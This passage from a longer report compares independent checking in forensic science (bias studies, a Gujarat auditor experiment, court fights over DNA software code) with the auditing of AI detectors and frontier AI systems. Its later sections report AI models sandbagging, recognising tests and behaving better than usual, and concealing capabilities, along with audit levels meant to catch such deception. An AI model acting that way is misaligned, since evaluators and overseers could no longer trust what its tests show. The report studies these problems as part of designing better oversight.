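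Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at another accredited laboratory and told them nothing about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive and only one agreed with the original conclusion. In 2020 a Georgia court overturned the man's conviction after a new analysis of the DNA data.

The study can't quite show that context biases DNA analysts, though it is often cited as proof. The researchers compared 17 people at one laboratory, who weren't told the story, with the original analysts at another, who were. They didn't assign analysts to the two groups at random, and the original analysts may have followed different rules for interpreting mixtures. The study shows more firmly that trained people at the same laboratory can disagree, since the 17 had the same data and no story but gave three different answers. When a judgement is that uncertain,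 an interest could easily influence it.

#### Which side the expert works for

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues recruited 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, trained them in two standard ways of scoring an offender's risk, and paid them to score the same case files. They randomly assigned each expert to meet a lawyer who claimed to work for either the prosecution or the defence. The experts believed the consultation was real.

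Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, an expert picked at random from the prosecution group would give a higher score than one from the defence group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the experts were unbiased. The effect was larger for the scoring method that required more personal judgement than for the one based mainly on facts such as age and criminal record.

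In real trials, lawyers can also look for an expert who already agrees with them. Random assignment ruled that out, so the difference must have arisen after the experts were hired, and a short meeting and a belief about who had hired them were enough to produce it.

#### Who assigns, pays and rechecks the auditor

The third experiment also measured what happened when somebody changed the arrangement. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures emissions and reports them to the state regulator, but the factory chooses the auditor and pays the bill. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on the study they published as *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For two years, a randomly chosen half of 473 factories had to follow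 new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated some of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. In response, the factories reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

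Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This is good evidence that the old rules, not a shortage of honest or competent auditors, caused the false reports.

### Employing, choosing, paying and rechecking

People often use "independent" for several arrangements that don't always occur together. A company can employ its own testers but let a regulator recheck their work. It can also hire an outside firm that depends on it for next year's fee. Most of the evidence above concerns more than one of these arrangements at once.

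| Who decides | How it could bias the result | Best evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the checker | Loyalty, promotion and the employer's priorities | Scandals in Houston and North Carolina | No experiment here isolates employment |
| Who chooses the checker | A company can avoid strict checkers | Gujarat | The new rules also changed payment and rechecking |
| Who pays the checker | The checker may want to please the client | Gujarat, and the experts who thought they worked for one side | Whether the money matters more than the feeling of being on a side |
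| Who rechecks the work | False or careless results go unnoticed | Repeat measurements in Gujarat and blind tests in Houston | How much rechecking would achieve on its own |

The experiment in Gujarat gives the strongest reason for changing how companies choose and pay their auditors, but it doesn't support either that change or rechecking auditors' work on its own. An auditor with a fixed fee might do less work if there were no fear of being caught. A rechecked auditor who still depended on the client might slant the results in the client's favour as far as seemed safe.

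Rechecking has a practical advantage over the other changes because it can work without them. A laboratory can stay inside the police, and a developer can keep a key, while an outsider tests a sample of the results. But the outsider must be free to choose the sample, because the people being checked could leave out their worst work.

### What separation can cost

Supporters of independence sometimes overlook its costs. A laboratory that leaves the police has to win its own budget, and many are too small to do so easily. Brooks found that 72 of the 326 American laboratories and laboratory systems had nine or fewer full-time-equivalent staff. Their average budget was under $1 million, and an independent laboratory would also have to pay for its own management out of that.

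The laboratories are already short of capacity. At the end of 2020, about 711,000 of their requests had been waiting more than 30 days. Money can also restore influence in another way. According to Route Fifty, Memphis officials were working to fund at least two positions at a Tennessee state laboratory so that it would give priority to Memphis cases. Kusluski is more optimistic and argues that forensic laboratories have grown important enough to seek their own funding.

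Separating analysts from the people who use their results can also harm the work. A detective may know which of 50 objects the attacker touched, and an analyst who can't ask may waste days on the others. This conflicts with the lesson from the DNA study, but laboratories can manage the conflict without changing who employs the analysts, by controlling the order in which they learn things. The analyst first interprets the sample from the crime scene and writes down the conclusion, and only then sees the suspect's profile or hears about the case.

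Separation does not guarantee good work either. The laboratory in Washington, DC, lost its accreditation in 2021 despite being independent of the police. An independent analyst can still hear a detective's theory or come to think of the police as the customer. The experts in the experiment by Murrie and colleagues were outside professionals with no permanent tie to either side, but they leaned towards the side they believed they were working for.

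### How well the findings apply to AI developers

Kusluski thinks the main problem with police control of crime laboratories is that people with no scientific training make scientific decisions, and that talk of bias distracts from this. If he is right, part of the case for independent laboratories doesn't apply to AI, because the people who run an AI developer's detector usually understand it better than anyone else does. Moving the testing outside the developer could reduce competence as well as bias.

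The DNA study applies poorly to a watermark detector's own calculation, because once a developer has fixed the key and the threshold, the detector gives the same text the same score regardless of what anyone hopes to find. The study applies better to claims about AI behaviour, since someone has to decide whether a chatbot's evasive answer counts as a refusal, or whether half of a dangerous recipe counts as help. A developer could easily reduce the risk of bias by hiding from the graders which model wrote each answer and which result would please their managers.

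The experiment on opposing experts suggests that hiring an outsider doesn't by itself prevent bias if the outsider thinks of the developer as the client. Employees might be more biased, since they have colleagues, careers and often shares at stake, but the experiment didn't test employees. Courts have some protection because the other side can hire its own expert, whereas when a developer commissions an AI audit, usually nobody commissions a second one to challenge it.

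Gujarat offers the closest comparison to an AI company that picks and pays its auditor. The temptation to misreport may have been unusually strong there, because factories faced penalties above a fixed limit. The EU Code sets no maximum error rate, so developers have no such limit to stay just below. If regulators do set one, they should expect reported error rates to cluster just below it unless somebody rechecks them. Rechecking a detector is fairly easy for someone who can run enough queries and has a collection of texts of known origin. Rechecking a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous is harder, because no instrument measures that directly.

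A developer chooses what to test and what to publish, even if its detector makes no calculation errors. Suppose the true false positive rate is 1%, and the developer tests the detector on 300 unmarked texts. On average, such a test would produce three false alarms, but there is about a 20% chance of one or none. If the developer runs five such tests on different collections and publishes only the best result, it has about a 67% chance of reporting a rate of 0.33% or lower. Every figure would be accurate, as the laboratory reports in North Carolina often were. Announcing the test material and the threshold in advance, and publishing every result, would prevent this without handing control of the detector to another organisation.

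Developers don't always benefit from reporting good results, either. OpenAI published the embarrassing results of its 2023 detector, and the EU Code's exception for text gives a developer that wants to keep its detector closed a reason to understate its accuracy. An outside tester would help catch understatement as well as exaggeration.

Houston's blind tests may be the easiest idea to transfer. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* presents them as a more accurate way to learn how reliable a forensic method is. They would be far simpler to run for AI detectors, because nobody would have to disguise their handwriting or use a police officer's name. A university with access to Claude's text detector could mix marked essays with essays from before language models existed and submit them all as ordinary queries. The university would know every right answer,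 and Anthropic would have no easy way to tell the test from real use.

Testing a model's behaviour blind is harder. Like the analysts who noticed the crowbar, a capable model may recognise an artificial situation and behave better than usual. The tester therefore has to make the scenario realistic, which may require examples of real use that mostly only the developer has.

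## Can a closed tool be fairly challenged? Court disputes over forensic algorithms

Blind tests can show how often a tool is wrong, but someone facing a particular result wants to know whether it is wrong about them, and may need to look inside the tool to find out. American courts have argued about this for nearly twenty years, mostly over breath-testing machines and DNA software whose makers keep the source code (the instructions programmers write to create a program) secret.

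### What DNA software computes

If one person leaves plenty of DNA on an object, an analyst can compare it with a suspect's by eye. The smear on the grip of a gun is much harder to interpret. It may hold tiny amounts from three or four people, some of whose genetic variants don't show up in the test at all, which analysts call drop-out. Probabilistic genotyping software weighs the possible explanations and reports a likelihood ratio:

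LR = probability of the data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person did

A likelihood ratio (LR) of 100 means the data are 100 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. An LR below 1 counts in the suspect's favour.

This example uses invented numbers. A trace comes from one person, and at one location in the genome the laboratory detects only variant 12, which accounts for 10% of the variants in the population. The suspect has variants 12 and 15, so he could have left the trace only if his 15 dropped out, meaning that the test failed to detect it. If the trace is his and each variant has a 20% chance of dropping out, the probability of detecting only 12 is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

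An unrelated person might have two copies of 12, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. (This assumes that a double copy always shows up.) Or they might have one 12 and another variant that dropped out, with probability 0.18 × 0.16, or about 0.029. The total is about 0.039, so the LR is 0.16 ÷ 0.039, or roughly 4.

If the chance of drop-out is 1% instead of 20%, the same calculation gives an LR of 0.84, which slightly favours the suspect. The software has to estimate this chance because nobody can read it directly from the sample, and the estimate can change which side the evidence supports.

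The software multiplies the LRs from many locations. An LR of 4 at each of 20 locations would give a combined LR of about a trillion. Even a large LR is not the probability of guilt. If any of 10,000 people could equally well have left a trace, an LR of 1,000 makes it only about 9% likely that the suspect did.

The two best-known commercial programs are TrueAllele, made by the American company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, developed by government institutes in New Zealand and South Australia. Both use more of the laboratory's data than my example does. STRmix, for instance, generates millions of hypothetical DNA profiles and evaluates how well each accounts for the observed one, as Judge Marc Lemieux explains in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Lemieux, 2025). New York City's medical examiner wrote a simpler program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which relied on estimated drop-out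 rates.

Defendants asked for the source code because a program can contain mistakes even if the theory behind it is sound. Upturn (2020), a non-profit that works on technology and equity, made this argument to a New Jersey court. It added that validation studies, in which a laboratory tests software on samples of known origin, only partly establish whether the software works correctly.

### The main disputes

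#### Breath tests in New Jersey

Twenty people accused of drink-driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol tester, and asked for its source code. The manufacturer, Draeger, considered the code a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court required Draeger to produce it, and one software firm examined it for the defendants and another for Draeger.

In *State v. Chun* (2008), the defendants' reviewers thought the breath-testing machine's code was badly written. More importantly, they found a mistake that could make the machine report a wrong result in the rare cases where police took a third breath sample. The court accepted the machine as generally reliable but ordered a correction.

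It also lowered the amount of breath the machine required from women over 60, because many of them couldn't blow enough air to complete the test. Data about people's lungs revealed that problem, which no one would have seen by reading the code. A code review would also have missed the problem in *State v. Cassidy* (2018), in which the same court considered a police sergeant accused of skipping a temperature check when he calibrated the machines, which put more than 20,000 breath tests in doubt.

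#### A refusal in California

Martell Chubbs faced trial in California for a murder committed in 1977, and the software TrueAllele linked him to DNA from the victim. His lawyers asked for the source code. TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, refused, arguing that competitors could use the code to copy the product, and the trial judge excluded the TrueAllele results.

An appeal court overturned that decision in January 2015, holding that Chubbs had not shown specifically enough why he needed the code to defend himself. I find this reasoning hard to accept, because a defendant would usually have to see the code before he could point to a particular mistake in it. But the court had reason to worry that if a general wish to look were enough, every defendant could demand every supplier's trade secrets.

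#### New York City's program becomes public

In 2016 a federal judge in Manhattan, Valerie Caproni, ordered the city's laboratory to give FST's code to the defence in a gun case, on condition that it be kept secret. Nathan Adams, a specialist in DNA software, examined the program and found a function that the published validation work had not described. The function discarded all the data from a location if the frequencies of the variants detected there added up to 97% or more.

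The news organisation ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the secrecy order, and in October 2017 she did. ProPublica then published the code online. By then the laboratory had used FST in about 1,350 cases and had replaced it with STRmix.

New York's highest court later faulted the way the city had approved its own tool, in *People v. Williams* (2020). Midpage's summary of the authorities cited in *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat* describes that ruling as criticism of "insular agency validation". The judges in *Rochat* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2022) overturned a murder conviction that had relied partly on FST.

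#### Opposite answers on TrueAllele

New Jersey prosecutors accused Corey Pickett and another man of firing into a crowd, killing one person and injuring a 10-year-old girl. DNA from two guns and a ski mask was unsuitable for traditional analysis, but TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on the mask and one of the guns (Associated Press, 2021).

Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics, testified that the source code was a trade secret. The company was willing to let a defence expert read it, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would owe a million dollars if the secret got out. Perlin also doubted that reading the code would do much good. It had about 170,000 lines, and at ten lines an hour a full review would take one person eight and a half years.

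The trial judge refused to order disclosure. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2021), three appeal judges reversed that decision and ordered prosecutors to produce the code and related documents under a protective order, which is a court's instruction to keep material secret. The appeal judges told trial courts to consider four things in such disputes:

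- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from experts
- how specific the request is
- whether a protective order or something similar can safeguard the maker's property
- anything else particular to the case.

Judge Fasciale wrote that "software is not immune from error", according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. The appeal judges were also unimpressed by the number of other courts that had accepted TrueAllele. They called this acceptance a "house of cards" because those courts had relied on one another's rulings.

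Within two weeks, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider. The ruling allowed the defence to examine the code but did not decide whether jurors should hear the TrueAllele result. Public accounts of the case include little about what anyone found there.

A year later, New York's highest court went the other way in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). John Wakefield had asked for TrueAllele's code before his murder trial and had not received it. Chief Judge DiFiore held that scientists in the field generally accepted TrueAllele's approach and that the trial judge had acted within his discretion in refusing Wakefield the code, but the court did not find the code free of mistakes. It also found no violation of Wakefield's right under the US Constitution to confront the witnesses against him, because it did not regard the program as a witness and his lawyers had been able to cross-examine Perlin.

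#### STRmix in New Jersey

New Jersey judges have remained open to DNA software since Pickett's victory. Paul Caneiro, accused of murdering four members of his family in 2018, tried to exclude results from two versions of STRmix. Judge Lemieux heard twelve days of testimony and argument, considered more than 180 exhibits and ruled in March 2025 that STRmix was reliable.

Computer scientists testified for Caneiro that nobody should trust the program without a comprehensive review of the software. Lemieux observed that none of them had completed one for the hearing. They had read the supporting documents, "called it lacking, and gone no further". That criticism is fair if they had a practical opportunity to do the review. STRmix's makers let defence experts read the code if they agree to keep it confidential, but a comprehensive review would also require months of paid work.

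Earlier rulings may also carry less weight than they used to. In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a full hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence, holding that the trial court still had a duty to check it despite a century of acceptance by judges. Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator* explains that the federal rulings prosecutors cited predated newer evidence on error rates. The case did not concern DNA software, but the same reasoning would make it harder for prosecutors to defend such software by listing the courts that have accepted it.

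### What access revealed

FST is the strongest example in favour of opening the code, because defendants couldn't dispute a function that nobody had told them about. That function could drop a location from the calculation. The program multiplies the LRs from every location, so leaving out one with an LR of 0.2 makes the total five times larger and the suspect look guiltier, while leaving out one with an LR of 5 helps the suspect. Critics argued that in practice the function tended to overstate the case for guilt, but the laboratory considered its effect minor.

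The evidence from STRmix is more mixed. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, disclosed that a coding error had affected some of their DNA results, and critics have since cited 60 affected cases. The developers dispute that account. STRmix (2021) cites a review of more than 20,000 cases that found 22 instances, or roughly one in a thousand. The rate is low, but the developers are describing their own product, and even a rare error can matter a good deal to the person whose case it affects.

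Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021) presents the prosecutors' response to both examples, that testing rather than reading code exposed the faults in FST and STRmix. This is partly true, since reviewers often learn where to look by running a program and noticing an odd result. But Adams needed access to FST to explain what the program was doing, and the court had to order it.

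Outsiders have also learned a lot without seeing the code. In 2018 Jo-Anne Bright, one of STRmix's developers, and colleagues pooled validation results from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three to six people. The program generally separated contributors from non-contributors well, but did worse when a person had left very little DNA or the mixture contained more people, which is useful for a defendant to know.

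Comparing two programs can also reveal differences that a code review might miss. In 2023 the psychologist William Thompson described a case in which analysts ran both STRmix and TrueAllele on the same difficult sample. Both results favoured the suspect, but STRmix calculated that the data were 24 times more probable if he had not contributed, while TrueAllele calculated that they were between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable, depending on the comparison population. Such a discrepancy can arise without a coding mistake in either program, because the developers made different modelling choices, and either set might look sensible to someone reading the code.

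### Is testing better than reading the code?

The makers' best argument is that a court should judge a program by its results, not by how well its code is written. If the program gives good results on thousands of samples whose contributors the tester knows, a badly written piece of code hardly matters. The prosecutors in Pickett's case put this as "science means testing", and Lemieux took a similar view: "If STRmix works (reliably), then it works." Prosecutors in Caneiro's case complained that most of the defence experts had never tried the program.

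I think the makers are right that testing should come first, because only testing shows how often the program goes wrong. It also exposes bad assumptions, such as an unrealistic drop-out rate, that someone reading the code could easily miss.

Testing can miss rare faults, however. A test on 300 random samples has about a three-in-four chance of missing a fault that affects one case in a thousand. The Alcotest's mistake appeared only when there was a third breath sample, and FST's hidden function ran only when the variants at a location were common. A tester who didn't know about these conditions might never have created them, but someone reading the code could have found them.

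LRs are also unusually difficult to test, because a tester knows who contributed to a sample but not whether the correct LR is ten thousand or ten million. The tester can partly check the program by comparing the sample with many non-contributors. If the program's probabilities are right, a non-contributor should receive an LR of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 comparisons. Checking an LR of a trillion this way would take trillions of comparisons, so for the largest LRs, courts rely much more on the model than on direct tests.

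Critics add that the makers chose the samples. According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Pickett*, Perlin had been involved in the studies in Pickett's case, and none was the kind of independent investigation a council of presidential science advisers had called for. In 2016 the council found enough support for TrueAllele and STRmix only on mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. The makers say that forensic scientists have rejected the council's report. But NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in a 2021 draft review that too little data was public for outsiders to assess how reliable such methods are.

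Many of the laboratories that test STRmix have no financial stake in it, so their results are better evidence than the maker's own claims. But they want to use the program, and they usually choose samples to see whether it can handle their own casework. The defence might want to test samples with more contributors or less DNA to see where it fails.

| What the checker receives | What it is good for | What it can easily miss |
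|---|---|---|
| Published validation studies | Learning the error rate on common kinds of sample | Rare conditions and changes made after the studies |
| The working program | Testing samples like the one in the case | The reason for a strange result |
| The code, under a protective order | Finding undocumented functions and rarely used faults | Poor assumptions and careless use by the laboratory |
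| Public code | Letting anyone look, including people with no case to win | Careless use by the laboratory |

A defendant would do best with both the working program and its source code, though courts and software makers sometimes discuss them as alternatives. Someone who finds a suspicious function in the code can then run the program to test whether it affects the result.

### Review under a protective order

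The judges in Pickett tried to satisfy both sides. Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) describes their arrangement, in which an independent expert who promises secrecy can evaluate the software before the judge decides whether to admit its results. The maker doesn't have to publish anything. A court can punish an expert who leaks the code, which should reassure the maker more than an ordinary contract would.

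It matters a lot who writes the terms. An expert who may take only handwritten notes can't search the code properly or run a modified version to see what changes. The risk of a million-dollar penalty would discourage many experts from looking at all. A judge can instead allow a computer with suitable tools, require access to earlier versions and set a penalty in proportion to the harm.

The cost of a review is harder to fix. Perlin's estimate of eight and a half years assumes reading every line at the same slow pace, while a real reviewer would concentrate on the parts relevant to the case. Even so, a few weeks of a specialist's time is expensive for a public defender, and most defendants plead guilty without any hearing on the science. Caneiro's lawyers also argued that an inspection during litigation is no substitute for independent verification and validation, in which engineers outside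 the development team systematically check software against its requirements. They have a point, because an expert hired by one side works to a deadline and looks for problems that bear on that case.

Secrecy also prevents defendants from learning what earlier defendants' experts found. While the New York order was in force, Adams knew about FST's hidden function but couldn't freely explain it to other people the program had helped convict. Each of them might have had to go to court and pay another expert to find the same thing. A better order would keep only the code secret and let the expert publish any fault that could have affected other cases, perhaps after giving the maker a month to respond.

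### Attempts to change the rules

#### Proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 already requires an expert witness who relies on software to show that its methods are reliable. But the rule may not apply if nobody testifies as an expert, for example when a police officer who doesn't know how a face-recognition program works reports its result.

In November 2024, the committee that advises on the federal rules of evidence agreed to address this. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) reports that the evidence it had in mind included a program's conclusions about DNA. The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's standards to such evidence even without an expert. The public could comment on a draft from August 2025 to February 2026.

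The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, considered the draft too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Civil Liberties Union, by contrast, told the committee that prosecutors were already using AI results without experts.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. It prepared a new version, which its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, sets out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Under this version, anyone who wanted to use an AI system's output would ordinarily have to notify the other side in advance and bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough.

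The notes to the new version suggest that a judge ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to it, for instance through "meaningfully available research licenses". Judges should also ask what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output. These questions would not create a right to source code, but they would give developers a commercial reason to allow outside testing, since customers would find it harder to use an untested tool in court.

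Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole effort on AI, partly because they couldn't settle how to define AI.

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises law professor Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to fill the gap with the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them. A police officer could not report what ChatGPT concluded, just as the officer could not report what a neighbour concluded, unless an existing exception applied. Furman's committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program.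 Bellin answers that the exceptions are surprisingly good at separating AI evidence that courts should admit from AI evidence they should exclude.

The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, in reserve. Under it, a party who says that AI fabricated a recording would have to offer evidence of this before the other side had to prove the recording more likely than not authentic. A positive result from a watermark detector would be obvious evidence to offer. But OpenAI's Shira Anderson told the committee in October that each company runs its own watermarking system and that there is no universal way to verify content (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). The need for the rule is still uncertain, as only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey said a litigant had challenged evidence before them as a deepfake.

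#### The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act

Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed a more direct solution, the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which would stop software makers from citing trade secrets to withhold relevant evidence in federal criminal proceedings. When he first introduced the bill, the Office of Rep. Mark Takano (2019) complained that judges "consistently side with developers", a claim that was more accurate before Pickett's case than after it.

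Takano reintroduced the bill in 2021 and, with Dwight Evans of Pennsylvania, in February 2024. The *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would also create federal testing standards for forensic software, in consultation with outside experts, and require that defendants receive reports on how the software performed in their cases. The other rules of criminal procedure would still apply, so a judge could presumably still order an expert to keep the code secret.

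The 2024 bill went to two House committees and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. None of the three versions became law. I think combining testing standards with access is the right approach, because each defendant would not have to establish the program's general reliability from scratch.

### Using an AI detector's result against someone

Suppose a university accuses a student of submitting an essay that ChatGPT wrote, because a watermark detector flagged it. That result has a likelihood ratio (LR) too. For OpenAI's text detector and a short psychology passage, it is about 80, the 80% detection rate divided by the 1% false positive rate. If the writer has changed a quarter of the words, the LR falls to 17. Both figures are high enough to justify asking the student some questions, but they are tiny compared with the LRs in DNA cases, and the university would need other evidence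 before punishing the student.

The student has less need of the source code than Pickett had, because a watermark detector is much simpler than software for interpreting DNA. It is also easier to test, since each sample in a test either carries the mark or doesn't, and there is no unknown correct LR to argue about. What the student lacks is information about this particular use of the detector:

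- the exact score and the threshold for a positive result
- the version of the detector that the university used, and whether the developer tested that version
- the error rates on texts of similar length and subject
- the opportunity to have an expert run other texts through the same version.

An expert bound by confidentiality could examine all this in days. The developer would need to hand over the key only if the dispute was about whether somebody had forged the mark.

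FST also shows why the version matters. If a developer changes its detector between the accusation and the hearing, running the essay again may give a different answer without revealing which was right. The signed record that the EU's Code of Practice requires proves only what the detector returned that day, not that it was correct. A developer would have to keep old versions available for as long as people can use their results against someone.

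The university's handling also needs checking, as the breath tests in *Cassidy* did. Someone might have submitted the wrong file, or pasted in a passage from Claude or ChatGPT that the student had quoted and acknowledged.

Letting defendants inspect a tool's code would not by itself make the tool reliable. Maura Grossman co-directs a Canadian project to build a free, open-source tool that helps courts recognise AI-generated evidence. The tool combines several algorithms that vote on whether an item is genuine. Loriggio (2026) reports in *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* that in both real situations where Grossman has tried it, the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful.

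The student's biggest disadvantage is the lack of a judge. A criminal court can order a company to produce its records, or exclude the evidence if the company refuses, as the trial judge in Chubbs's case did. A university panel can't compel Anthropic or OpenAI to do anything, but it can decline to rely on a result that the student's expert has had no chance to examine. If enough universities did so, developers who wanted their detectors to be useful in such cases would have to offer a confidential review.

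## Can outsiders check claims about AI behaviour?

An independent expert can check a watermark detector in days by running it on texts of known origin. Checking claims about how an AI system behaves takes longer and leaves more doubt, because the tester seldom has a set of right answers and may not be testing the system that people use.

### Why behaviour is harder to check than a mark

A claim that a model won't help anyone build a weapon covers every possible request, in any wording, but testers can try only a sample. If, hypothetically, the model gave a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who made 1,000 attempts would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one, while someone who automated 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. Real attackers can do better because they refine wording that comes close.

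Claims about what a model can't do are also hard to check because a model can fail a test it is able to pass. The tester may have asked in the wrong way or allowed too little time, or the model may have underperformed strategically, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect sandbagging to become more likely as systems grow more capable. A model that recognises a test can mislead testers by behaving better than usual or by concealing what it can do.

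The system that customers use also keeps changing. Without retraining the model, a developer can rewrite its standing instructions, loosen a filter, connect it to new tools or send some users' questions to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

They describe three other ways to examine one part of a company correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the whole:

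- An auditor may examine the best-known product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of software that carries out a long series of steps by itself.
- A company may protect its public product well but its servers badly. A thief who copied the model could then run it without any safeguards.

The last of these is a realistic worry, since thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading developers.

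Some of the evidence exists only inside the company. Outsiders who use the product can't see whether managers overruled a safety team, what an unreleased model did in testing, or whether the company published all its test results. Even if the company published all of this, much of it would mean little to anyone without specialist knowledge.

### What a full audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues propose what they call frontier AI auditing. An outsider with "deep, secure access to non-public information" would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal covers companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and mainly concerns models whose weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, remain private.

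Verification here means confirming that a statement is true, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring how a model behaves, such as how often it gives dangerous advice. An auditor has to do both, because a company can make only true statements and still have poor safeguards.

An audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and harms that develop as people interact with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or caused no very significant harm.

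#### Access

Auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them send inputs to the model and see its outputs, with a generous limit on the number of queries. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets them see all of them. Auditors may also need a version of the model without its safeguards.

Besides the model, outsiders may need incident reports, meeting notes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. At the higher levels, they would also examine how the company used its computing power. If the records account for only part of it, the company may have trained a model it hasn't disclosed, or may not know what its staff are doing.

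Other industries already let outsiders examine secrets. Companies negotiating a merger, for example, use "clean teams", whose members may read the other side's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. An AI auditor could work at the developer's offices or on a device the developer has secured. The arrangement should protect the auditor's secrets too, because a developer that could watch the tests could train its next model to pass them. Working with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit OpenMined has tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that no customer was using.

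If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may. Without a rule like this, a company could benefit from withholding a bad record.

#### Four levels of assurance

The proposal's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

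| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with some filters off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
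| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access with all safeguards removable; decision records; staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
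| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspections at short notice; checks on the hardware; several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything the tests don't cover. The biggest practical change is at AAL-2, where the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model being audited is the one customers get. At AAL-3, a certificate lapses when something important changes. AAL-4 borrows from arms control. Its designers have in mind an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat.

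In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

The levels measure how thoroughly the auditor investigated, and an audit at any level could conclude that a company's safeguards are poor. A customer who reads that a model "passed an AAL-1 audit" may still think somebody has shown it to be safe, when the auditor may have spent three weeks with it and accepted most of what the company said. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't call such a brief engagement an audit. Financial auditors have long faced a similar misunderstanding, because the public expects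 them to rule out fraud.

#### Who should do it, and who is proposing it

They want private auditors to do most of the auditing, under government supervision. They share the doubts about whether public agencies can keep pace with AI, and they don't want one institution to have too much power over it. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would pay for the audit, as the central fund did in Gujarat.

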